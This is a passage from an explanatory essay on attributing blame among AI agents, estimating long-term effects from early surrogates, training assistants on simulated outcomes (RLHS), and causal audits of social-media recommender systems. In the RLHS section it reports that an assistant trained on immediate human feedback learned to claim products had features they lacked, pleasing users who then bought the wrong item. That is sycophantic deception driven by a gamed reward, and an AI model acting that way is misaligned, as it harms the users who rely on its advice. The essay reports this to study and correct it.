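### Where blame rules conflict

Triantafyllou and colleagues measure a team's failure by the gap between its expected return and the best it could have achieved, and ask how to divide the blame for that gap. Besides efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property, they want **performance monotonicity**, which requires that an agent's blame not rise when it switches to a policy that makes the team do better and the other agents keep theirs. They prove that no rule can have all four properties.

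An invented example shows the conflict. One AI agent writes code, and another can check it. Checking helps when the first agent writes carelessly but wastes time when it writes carefully. The table gives the team's return.

| | Careful code | Careless code |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer checks | 8 | 6 |
| Reviewer does not check | 10 | 5 |

Suppose the coder is careless. The reviewer should check, because the team's outcome is 6 with the check and 5 without it. But the Shapley value assigns the reviewer a blame of 1 for checking and only 0.5 for not checking. This is because the calculation also includes the order in which the coder improves first, and when the coder is careful, checking lowers the team's outcome by 2.

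| Rule | Reviewer's blame for checking | Reviewer's blame for not checking | Total blame if the reviewer checks (loss: 4) | Total blame if not (loss: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average participation | 0.67 | 1.17 | 2 | 3.67 |

**Marginal contribution** assigns each agent blame for the improvement it could have made alone, much as difference rewards do. It gives the reviewer the right incentive, but the total blame can be more or less than the loss. In an experiment with four agents, it assigned too much blame when any one of them could have fixed the problem. It assigned none when at least two had to change together, as the assistant and the bank would have had to in the loan case.

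**Average participation** is the researchers' own rule. For each possible group of agents, it works out how much the group could have improved the result and splits that amount equally among the members who affect it, then averages over all the groups. The total never exceeds the loss, and the rule satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity, but it leaves part of the loss unassigned. The **Banzhaf index**, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every group equal weight, can assign more than the whole loss. In the loan case it gives each event 1/2, for a total of 1.5.

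All of these rules assume that the reviewer knows how each agent behaves. When Triantafyllou and colleagues used estimates instead, the Shapley value typically gave an agent too much blame, and the error grew with the uncertainty. One safeguard is to give each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. However, the total blame then shrinks as the evidence gets weaker, so a company could benefit from keeping poor records of its agents.

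Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that there is "no single best choice" among these rules. They add that no ranking of the properties suits every case, and that applying a general analysis like theirs without further justification could harm the agents who get the blame.

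## Estimating outcomes that arrive too late

Blame rules divide responsibility for an outcome that has already happened, but a developer often has to judge an agent's actions long before the outcome occurs. If the developer of the career assistant waits a year to count defaults, many more users will have followed the same advice by then. The developer can instead predict the late outcome from an early measurement, called a surrogate. In cancer trials, for example, researchers may use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

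### The surrogate index

One early measurement rarely captures everything that matters, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several into a single prediction of the late outcome. The method needs two datasets. An experiment records each person's treatment (W), traits (X) and early measurements (S), but not the late outcome (Y). Historical records of other people contain their traits, early measurements and late outcomes, but not their treatment.

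The researchers first use the historical records to predict the late outcome from the early measurements and traits. This prediction is the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, historical records]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated people (W = 1) with the untreated (W = 0):

τ = E{ E[μ(S, X) | W = 1, X] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0, X] }

The inner averages compare people with the same traits, and the outer average is taken over everyone in the experiment. If the prediction is linear, the estimate is the sum of the treatment's effects on the early measurements, each multiplied by that measurement's weight in the historical records.

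In the loan case, suppose the assistant's advice is unrelated to anything else about its users. After three months, the developer knows who has quit and who has taken the loan, but the slump has not come. In historical records, the default rate within a year is 100% for people who quit and borrow, 20% for people who do only one of these, and zero for people who do neither. Half of the users have the loan, so the average predicted default rate is 0.6 for users told to quit and 0.1 for users told to stay. The difference of 0.5 is the correct causal effect, and the developer can calculate it nine months before the year ends.

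The method relies on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** this is exchangeability again, among people in the experiment with the same recorded traits. Random assignment guarantees it.
- **Surrogacy:** once we know a person's early measurements and traits, the treatment tells us nothing more about the late outcome.
- **Comparability:** people with the same early measurements and traits have the same distribution of late outcomes in the experiment as in the historical records.

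If the developer recorded loans but not resignations, surrogacy would fail. The same share of each group has loans, so the index would predict no effect. The developer could not detect this failure from the data, because neither data set contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up data. They treated Riverside County as the experiment and hid its late outcomes. They used three other sites as the historical records and hid who had received the training there. In Riverside, the training had raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Using only the first six quarters of Riverside's data, the surrogate index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. The average effect in those six quarters was 11.7 points, but the benefit later faded.

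When the researchers restored the hidden data, surrogacy passed their test at six quarters but comparability failed. Later employment was about 1 percentage point lower for people in Riverside than for people elsewhere with the same early record. A constant gap like this doesn't bias the estimated effect, because it shifts the predictions for both groups equally, but a gap that varied with the early measurements could. The estimate also depends heavily on surrogacy, because without that assumption the same six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points.

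### The surrogate paradox

Suppose the developer changes the assistant so that it ends every conversation with a question. In a short randomised trial, the change adds 0.5 weekly sessions per user. In the historical records, the percentage of users who still subscribe after a year (yearly retention) is 2 percentage points higher for each extra weekly session. The predicted effect on yearly retention is therefore 0.5 × 2 = +1 percentage point.

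A year later, retention has fallen by 1 point. The extra sessions raised it by 1 point, but the constant questions wore users out, which lowered it by 2 points and did not show up in the number of sessions. This is a **surrogate paradox**, in which the surrogate predicts the wrong sign for the long-term effect. The surrogacy assumption failed because users with the new version are more likely to leave than users with the old version and the same number of sessions.

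A better set of measurements could have revealed the problem. Suppose the change led 4% more users to mute the assistant's notifications, and the records linked muting to a 50-point drop in retention. If the weight on sessions stayed the same, the index would be 0.5 × 2 − 0.04 × 50 = −1. Athey and colleagues make a similar point about clickbait. A misleading advert can look good for sales when judged by clicks alone, and adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) extend the approach to many noisy measurements of a hidden user state, using a form of regression that shrinks the weights on those measurements.

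Recording every route from the treatment to the outcome is still not enough. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy also fails if a hidden cause affects both the early and late outcomes. Suppose the sessions themselves wear people out, so that each extra one lowers retention by 2 points. In the records, more sessions still go with higher retention, because people with more free time use the assistant more and are also less likely to cancel. The index again predicts +1 when the truth is −1, even though the whole effect now runs through sessions. The trial and the session records would look the same in both versions of the example.

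### What technology companies do

Online platforms constantly have to estimate the long-term effects of a change before they can measure them. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. A standard task is to use a week of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a new ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later. The paper suggests that changes to a chatbot's model or instructions may raise a similar problem.

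The participants found it hard to beat the simplest proxy, the short-term effect on the same metric. To estimate an effect on activity in six months, for example, a platform measures the effect on activity this week. This works less well for rare events such as travel bookings, for new products, and for changes that earn more money now but drive users away later. Participants were generally sceptical of complicated indices, because decision-makers want to know why a number changed.

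Companies validate a proxy by checking whether it would have led to the same decisions as a longer experiment. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) did this at Netflix, comparing the index with results after two months. The two agreed about statistical significance in about 95% of tests, but always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right in about 79%, because that share of the two-month results was not significant. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also passed the two-month test, and the index identified 65% of all the changes that passed.

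*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared estimates from a surrogate index with estimates from revenue after 18 months, and could not distinguish them once the index had more than a month of data. Choosing whom to target based only on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign over time, but they named content quality as an exception. Sigerson and colleagues give several examples.

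| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removes some quality checks, including one against clickbait, for some users | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Higher than in the comparison group after three months |

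The rarity of reversals therefore gives the developer of a career assistant little reassurance, because a change to the assistant's advice is a change in quality, and users may not discover bad advice for months. The paper also acknowledges that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

Participants preferred to learn the link between early and late outcomes from past experiments, because hidden causes, such as how much free time a user has, distort that link in ordinary user records. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on ordinary records were often biased and sometimes got the sign of the effect wrong.

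But few companies have enough long experiments. An index with ten components needs at least ten of them. Companies also usually stop obviously harmful changes early, so they have less evidence about how well a proxy detects harm than about how well it detects benefits.

Chance can also create a false link between early and late effects. If one group happens to contain keener users, its early and late activity will both be higher, even if the treatment does nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) develops an estimator for cases where past experiments had small effects and hidden causes influence both early and late outcomes.

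A proxy can also stop predicting the outcome once people try to raise the proxy itself. One participant described how a team could raise seven-day activity by sending a notification every seven days. Seven-day activity would then no longer predict activity at 60 days as it had in the past. A later section covers agents that learn to do something similar.

Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments are valuable for checking a proxy. However, the outcomes they discuss are mostly measures of business success, and a user may keep paying for a career assistant without getting good advice from it.

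### Correcting for a hidden cause

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) shows how to correct for a hidden cause using two imperfect proxies for it. One proxy, W, is a noisy measure of the hidden cause that the treatment and the early measurements do not affect. (W no longer stands for the treatment here.) The other proxy, Z, is also related to the hidden cause but has no separate link to the late outcome once we account for the early measurements. The errors in W must be unrelated to Z.

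When free time is hidden in the retention example, W could be the weekly free time users reported at signup, and Z could be how often they play an unrelated puzzle game. Adding reported free time to the index as an ordinary trait would remove only part of the distortion, because people report it inaccurately. Data on puzzle game play provides a way to average out those errors.

Suppose that, among users with the same number of sessions, frequent players report an average of 3 more hours of free time than other users and have 6 points higher retention. Each hour of free time then adds 2 points of retention. Suppose also that each extra weekly session goes with 2 more hours of free time. Free time then accounts for a rise of 4 points per session, but retention in the records rises by only 2, so the session itself must lower it by 2. Adding 0.5 sessions therefore lowers retention by 1 point,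 which is the right answer.

In general, the method looks for a "bridge function" h that satisfies this equation in the historical records:

E[Y | Z, S, X] = E[h(W, S, X) | Z, S, X]

In the example, h is 2W − 2S plus a constant. The researchers then calculate h for everyone in the experiment and compare the two groups, as they would with the ordinary index.

Hung and Chen tested the method on Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. They used earnings and employment in the second and third years as the early measurements, and weekly earnings in the fourth year as the late outcome. They randomly divided the trial's participants into an "experiment" and "historical records", so the two groups were comparable by design.

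| Method | Estimated effect on weekly earnings ($) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 15.30 | 5.49 |
| Ordinary surrogate index | 7.05 | 3.70 |
| Ordinary index with both clues as extra traits | 7.30 | 3.69 |
| Proximal surrogate index | 16.43 | 7.92 |

Hung and Chen suggest that the ordinary index does not separate two reasons for low early earnings. Some people earned little because they were in training that later raised their earnings, and others because they had less ability. The new estimate is much closer to the trial's result, but its standard error is so large that 7.05 is well within its margin of error. The clues it uses are also debatable. Z was whether English was a person's first language, which might affect later earnings in ways the method assumes it does not.

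The method still fails on the original retention example, where fatigue affects retention directly rather than through sessions, because it assumes that the treatment has no such direct effect. The data cannot show a direct effect, since nobody in it has both a recorded treatment and a recorded late outcome.

### Treatments that continue

Unlike a training course, which ends, a new version of an assistant keeps affecting its users every day. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) argues that surrogacy cannot reasonably hold for such a treatment, because it continues to affect people after the early measurement. Because the historical records describe users of the old version, a surrogate index estimates the effect of a treatment that stops at the early measurement.

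The error can be large. Suppose 2% of the remaining subscribers cancel each month with the old version and 3% with the new one, and nobody returns. After a year, 78.5% of subscribers remain with the old version and 69.4% with the new one, a loss of about 9 points. But a surrogate index that uses subscriptions after one month applies the old 2% rate to the other eleven months, so it predicts that 77.7% will remain, a loss of only 0.8 points.

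Tran and colleagues instead learn from the short experiment how each version changes a user's state from one period to the next, then apply those changes repeatedly. They do this with the action value from reinforcement learning:

q(s, a) = E[y | s, a] + γ E[q(s′, a′)]

Here y is the outcome in the current period, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next treatment. The long-term effect is the discounted difference between always giving the treatment and never giving it. This method needs no historical records, but the recorded state must include everything relevant to what happens next, and the treatment must keep working in the same way. If fatigue builds up unseen and monthly cancellations rise from 3% to 4% after six months, 65.2% of users will remain. The true loss is then about 13 points, not the 9 estimated from the first month's data.

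In simulations of a streaming service and of treatment for sepsis, the method's estimates generally matched the true effects. But when the researchers hid an important part of the state in the streaming simulation, the method severely underestimated the effect.

In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a related method on two real experiments at the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users. They used the early part of each experiment to predict the rest. On average, their method reduced bias by 59.8% compared with two simpler forecasts, one of which assumed that the early effect would stay the same.

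### Training on simulated consequences

These methods estimate the average effect of a change, but training an assistant requires a score for each conversation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from people's judgements of the assistant's responses. People who judge a response straight away have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess by sounding optimistic.

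*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After a conversation, a language model simulates what the user decides and what happens next, and the evaluator judges the assistant only after seeing this simulated outcome.

They tested it with chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping test, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the simulated user had to ask about them. Buying a product without a required feature, such as an 8K screen, had a utility of −1, and buying nothing had a utility of 0. Buying a suitable product had a utility equal to the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A model with 70 billion parameters simulated the user and the outcomes and acted as the evaluator. For each type of advice, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons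 between pairs of conversations.

The table gives results for a shop assistant with 7 billion parameters, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback during training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

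With immediate feedback, the assistant learned to say that products had features they lacked. Simulated users were delighted and bought the wrong thing.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with two versions of a slightly larger assistant. Right after deciding, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the RLHF version and 3.69 for the RLHS version. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 for RLHF and 3.71 for RLHS. True utility was −0.16 with RLHF and 0.43 with RLHS. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to keep or return the product, was 64% with RLHF and 23% with RLHS.

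The method depends on the simulator, though less than one might expect. The assistant's own model simulated outcomes less accurately than the larger one but still produced a positive utility. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant cannot bias the simulator's forecast through what it says in the conversation, as long as the simulator is not given that conversation. They also prove that the error from simulating a limited number of steps shrinks exponentially as that number grows. With a discount of 0.9 per step, stopping the simulation after 50 steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most 0.05 times the range of possible rewards per step. This bound does not cover mistakes in the simulation.

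In the shop, the simulator only has to determine whether a product has a feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of cause and effect. For career advice, the simulator would have to predict the bank's sales agent and the slump. If it left out the loan, simulated users who quit would default 20% of the time and those who stayed never would, so quitting would appear to raise the risk of default by 0.2 instead of 0.5. In the earlier example, leaving a bad job was worth an increase of up to 0.4, so evaluators would approve of the harmful advice and training would reinforce it.

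## What audits of recommender systems can attribute

A simulated user can stand in for a real one only if both react to software in the same way, and checking that requires evidence about real people. Most of this evidence concerns social media recommender systems, which billions of people have used for years and which are easier to experiment on than a career assistant. A researcher can create an account and see how the system responds, or rearrange the posts in a volunteer's feed. An experiment on a career assistant could involve advising someone to quit a job.

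Attribution is still hard, because a user's history mixes the system's choices with the user's own. In the causal model that Sharma and colleagues use, the user's response to a recommendation depends partly on earlier tastes and then shapes the next recommendation. If 60 of the last 100 videos someone watched came from far-right channels, that person may have gone looking for them or may have clicked on whatever was at the top of the list, and the viewing record would look the same either way.

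An auditor can intervene in this loop by changing the user's behaviour and observing what the system recommends, or by changing the recommendations and observing the effect on the user. Most audits do only one of these.

### Scripted accounts

The simplest audits use scripted accounts that watch videos by a fixed rule, such as always clicking on the top recommendation. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, describe audits of YouTube in which blindly following recommendations led to increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false videos. But studies of real people's browsing found that viewers mostly reached extreme videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites. The researchers ask why, if the algorithm favours extreme content, recommendations aren't the main reason people watch it. They call this the amplification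 paradox.

They explain the paradox with a simulation of 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. Each item has a utility for each user, which measures how much that user wants it. Extreme items have a high utility for only a few users. The system finds the ten users whose past choices are most similar to a given user's and recommends what those ten consumed.

In one version, new users pick at random from the recommendations, much as a scripted account does. Wherever they start, extreme items take up a growing share of what they see. For users who start with one far-right item, the far-right share rises from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. In the other version, users tend to pick the items they want most. On average, they then consume less extreme content than they would if they chose by taste from the whole catalogue. The same algorithm therefore seems to amplify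 extreme content for users without preferences and reduce it for users who have them.

Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. Far-right items make up 12.5% of the simulated catalogue, so a share of 17% is higher than random selection would produce on average. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues instead compare what a user consumes with what that user's tastes alone would lead them to consume. By this measure, if a topic makes up 50% of someone's consumption, the system has amplified it if their tastes alone would have led to 25%, and reduced it if they would have led to 60%.

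The researchers tried only one set of parameters, and they offer the model as a possible explanation of the paradox, not as a realistic description of YouTube. It also keeps every user's tastes fixed, so it cannot test the most serious charge against recommenders, that they change what people want. But the criticism of scripted accounts holds, because such an account can only show what YouTube offers to someone who always follows its recommendations, which very few people do.

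### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used real people's viewing histories in their audit, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose 125 histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of 87,988 people in the US. Of the 125 histories, 93 came from a group that watched a lot of far-right news. For each history, four bots, each with its own YouTube account, went through two phases.

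- **Learning:** All four bots watch the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube has the same information about each of them.
- **Observation:** A control bot watches the person's next 60 videos. The other three follow rules. One always takes the top recommendation in the sidebar, one picks at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel and then subtracted:

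estimated preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive result means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The average was positive for all three rules. The difference was small for centrists and grew by 0.002 to 0.003 with each far-right video in the learning phase. The standard deviation is 0.08, so thirty such videos widen the difference by roughly one standard deviation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect.

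However, the control bot does not show what the person would have watched without a recommender. The real person chose those videos while YouTube was recommending others, and perhaps after years of its recommendations. Suppose the person's videos have an average score of 0.20 and the rule-following bot's have 0.12. The method attributes the difference of 0.08 to preference. But if the person would have averaged 0.05 without any YouTube recommendations, the recommender has raised the score by 0.15, which the subtraction doesn't measure. The experiment is good evidence that YouTube was not leading people to higher-scoring videos than they were already choosing, but it provides little evidence about how they came to choose those videos.

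The result also applies only to a particular period. YouTube made large changes to its algorithm in 2019, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues believe the earlier version cannot be recreated for a test. Their bots also watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, and YouTube might respond differently to the same videos watched at a normal pace.

### Cloned accounts

Recent audits have turned to short-video apps, which learn from how long people watch as well as what they click. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok's mobile app by cloning accounts. They recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok about its viewing, then sent matching data from new accounts that had never played the videos. In a test with cooking videos, the clones' feeds were statistically indistinguishable from the original's and contained far more cooking than those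 of fresh accounts. Researchers can then have clones with the same history behave differently and see how each behaviour affects the feed.

They first tried this with clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the next videos for clones that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for clones that skipped them, and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not Interested", which was close to the level for an account with no history.

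The researchers then tested whether a rejected topic would return. After rejecting a topic for 200 videos, some clones began watching it again while others with the same history kept rejecting it. Among clones that had only skipped videos, those that resumed watching got significantly more of the topic in all five runs on cooking, four of five on fitness and two of five on sports betting. Significant increases were less common among clones that had used the "Not Interested" button.

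If a user complained that TikTok kept showing them betting videos, both sides could cite these results. TikTok could point out that its button works and that the topic returned only after the account started watching it again. The user could answer that TikTok hides the button in a menu, and that someone trying to give up gambling is likely to slip once or twice.

Nobody was watching these videos, so the experiment shows how the feed responds to behaviour but not how it affects people. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to model how people respond by using simulated users trained on records of real behaviour. They found that the range of content narrowed significantly as the simulated users kept watching. Simulated users are an improvement on blind clicking, but they can't show whether a narrower feed changes a real person's opinions or health.

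### Experiments on real feeds

To find out how a feed affects people, researchers have to change real feeds at random. The best-known attempt took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes how academics and Meta researchers studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, some got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual algorithmic one.

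These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But the researchers found no significant change in the users' political attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. A related experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Attitudes again stayed the same, although people knew less about the news.

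The dispute that followed was about the control group. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, 2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. In separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

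The emergency changes could account for much of the original study's result. That study reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Suppose the share was 10% in the chronological feed and 5.9% in the algorithmic feed. If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been 7.8% without them, only 22% lower than in the chronological feed. This is a rough illustration, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and their periods did not match exactly. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in election misinformation may also have affected their estimate.

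Randomisation still made the comparison fair, but the study compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean version of Facebook, so it can't show how that feed compares with the algorithm Facebook used at other times. The academics had final say over what they published, according to Princeton SPIA, but Meta controlled the system they were studying. The project's independent rapporteur told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers did not discuss them widely, Courthouse News reported. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the changes.

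Later experiments used browser extensions to change feeds without the platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. For a week, the extension moved such posts down for some users and added more of them for others. On a 0-to-100 scale of warmth towards the other party, users who saw fewer of these posts averaged 2.11 points higher than their control group, and users who saw more averaged 2.48 points lower than theirs. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, only just exclude zero.

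Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months. Some ranked constructive posts higher, and one added reliable news. Taken together, they reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Effects this small are common in the field. The researchers note that the gap between feelings about the two parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as it normally grows in two and a half years. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

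Both studies show that the content of a feed can change how people feel about their opponents. But the researchers designed the changes to the feeds themselves, so the results don't show how much polarisation the platforms' own algorithms had caused.

### Switching an algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers paid 4,965 US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

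Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of opinions about policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off changed the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant. That estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the shift from switching it on. Neither switch changed affective polarisation.

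| Experiment | Change to the feed | People, including controls | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | Algorithm off | About 23,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Instagram, 2020 | Algorithm off | About 21,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithm on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X, 2023 (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithm off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | None detected |
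| X, 2024 (Piccardi and colleagues) | Fewer hostile posts | 727 | 1 week | 2.11 points warmer to the other party |
| X, 2024 (Piccardi and colleagues) | More hostile posts | 529 | 1 week | 2.48 points colder to the other party |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 (Stray and colleagues) | Five new algorithms | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Polarisation down 0.027 standard deviations |

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts that people follow explain this. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so switching the algorithm off does not remove its influence. The researchers found that chronological feeds for users who had switched to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of users who had never switched.

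This makes switching an algorithm off a poor test for past harm. Suppose an algorithm shifts a person's opinions by 0.12 standard deviations in its first weeks, and the shift lasts. An auditor who switches the algorithm off a year later will measure no effect, although the algorithm caused the whole shift. Similarly, deleting the career assistant after the user has resigned would not bring back the job. The null results from Facebook and Instagram are therefore compatible with a large earlier effect, but they are not evidence of one.

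The asymmetry may also reflect a difference between the two groups of users. Those who had the algorithm switched on had previously chosen the chronological feed, and they may be easier to influence for some reason nobody measured. The results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that personality differences could still contribute. A stronger test would switch the algorithm on for a random group of new users and later switch it off for a random half of them.

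### What changes when everyone gets the feed

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with hundreds of millions of users. The results leave out much of the interference between users, because the people who write the posts hardly notice the experiment. If a platform stopped promoting outrage to everyone, politicians and journalists who rely on outrage for attention might change what they write. Stray and colleagues say that their design cannot estimate such effects. They expect that changing the feeds of all users would reduce polarisation more than they measured, partly because less polarised people tend to share less polarising posts.

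Interference can also shrink the measured difference between the two groups. If treated users share fewer hostile posts, their friends in the control group see fewer of them too, so the control group no longer shows what would have happened without the treatment. Even without interference, an experiment on a few users cannot settle whether an algorithm polarised a country, because that would require a comparison with a country where nobody had used the algorithm.

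What an audit can attribute also depends on when it measures effects. Stray and colleagues argue that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, so six months is probably long enough to capture its lasting effect. That seems reasonable for time spent on a platform, but less convincing for harms that build up over years, such as an eating disorder or a gambling habit. Effects can also fade. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people felt angrier and sadder while reading a feed with more hostile posts, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions afterward.

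A surrogate index could extend these results, but it would need to include the accounts people followed, not just their time spent on X, to capture the mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues propose.

### Access to the platforms' data

Even a long experiment may test an algorithm that the platform has changed by the time someone complains about it. Platforms don't publish a register of significant changes to their algorithms, and Bagchi and colleagues note that the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of Facebook's 63 emergency changes. A company that knew researchers were studying it could also temporarily improve its feed.

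Audits done without the company's help have their own limits. NYU CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that real-world experiments on a platform's features usually require its cooperation, which is rarely available. Browser extensions avoid that requirement, but they can't change feeds in mobile apps, where people do most of their scrolling. To clone TikTok accounts, Kaplan and colleagues had to get around the app's encryption and work out undocumented data formats.

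Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Qualifying researchers can ask for data already public on the service. For internal data, they have to apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and data security. This route opened on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules came into force. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to the protection of minors, or what platforms do to reduce those risks. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security risk.

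The Commission's rules give examples of data that researchers may request, including records of what individual users saw and the results of platforms' own A/B tests, which compare two versions of a feature on randomly chosen users. The test results may be more useful for attribution, because even detailed records of what people saw mix the effects of users' choices with those of the system, while an A/B test separates them by design. But Article 40 only lets researchers request data, not order new experiments. If a platform never tested its algorithm against a safer one, or never measured the harm in question, researchers will have no result to request.

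### From an average to one person

Even a perfect experiment on the right algorithm would give an average effect, which can hide serious harm to a few people. If a feed made 1% of users 30 points colder towards the other party and left everyone else unchanged, average warmth would fall by 0.3 points. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues had a margin of error of about 2 points, so it would almost certainly have missed that drop.

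As in the trial of the loan case, even a clear average effect gives only a range of answers about individuals. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 25.2% of people who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable. The chronological group suggests that 19.6% would have thought so without the algorithm. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 22% of those who switched and held this opinion (5.6 of every 25.2) held it because of the algorithm.

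The true share could be anything from 22% to 100%. It would be 100% if the algorithm had caused all 25.2% to hold the opinion and the other 19.6% to abandon it. That is far-fetched, but the experiment can't rule it out. If we assume that the algorithm never caused anyone to abandon the opinion, the share is exactly 22%, and this person would probably have held the opinion anyway.

Information about the person could change that estimate. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, so the share may be higher for them and close to zero for Democrats. But the sample was too small to test such differences reliably, and each further detail about the person would add uncertainty.

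An auditor can reconstruct part of what happened to one user. If the platform kept the user's viewing history, the auditor could replay it on cloned accounts up to a certain day, then skip the harmful videos to see whether the feed would have stopped showing them. Unless the platform also kept the old algorithm, this would test only the current one. It also couldn't show how the user would have felt after watching something else.

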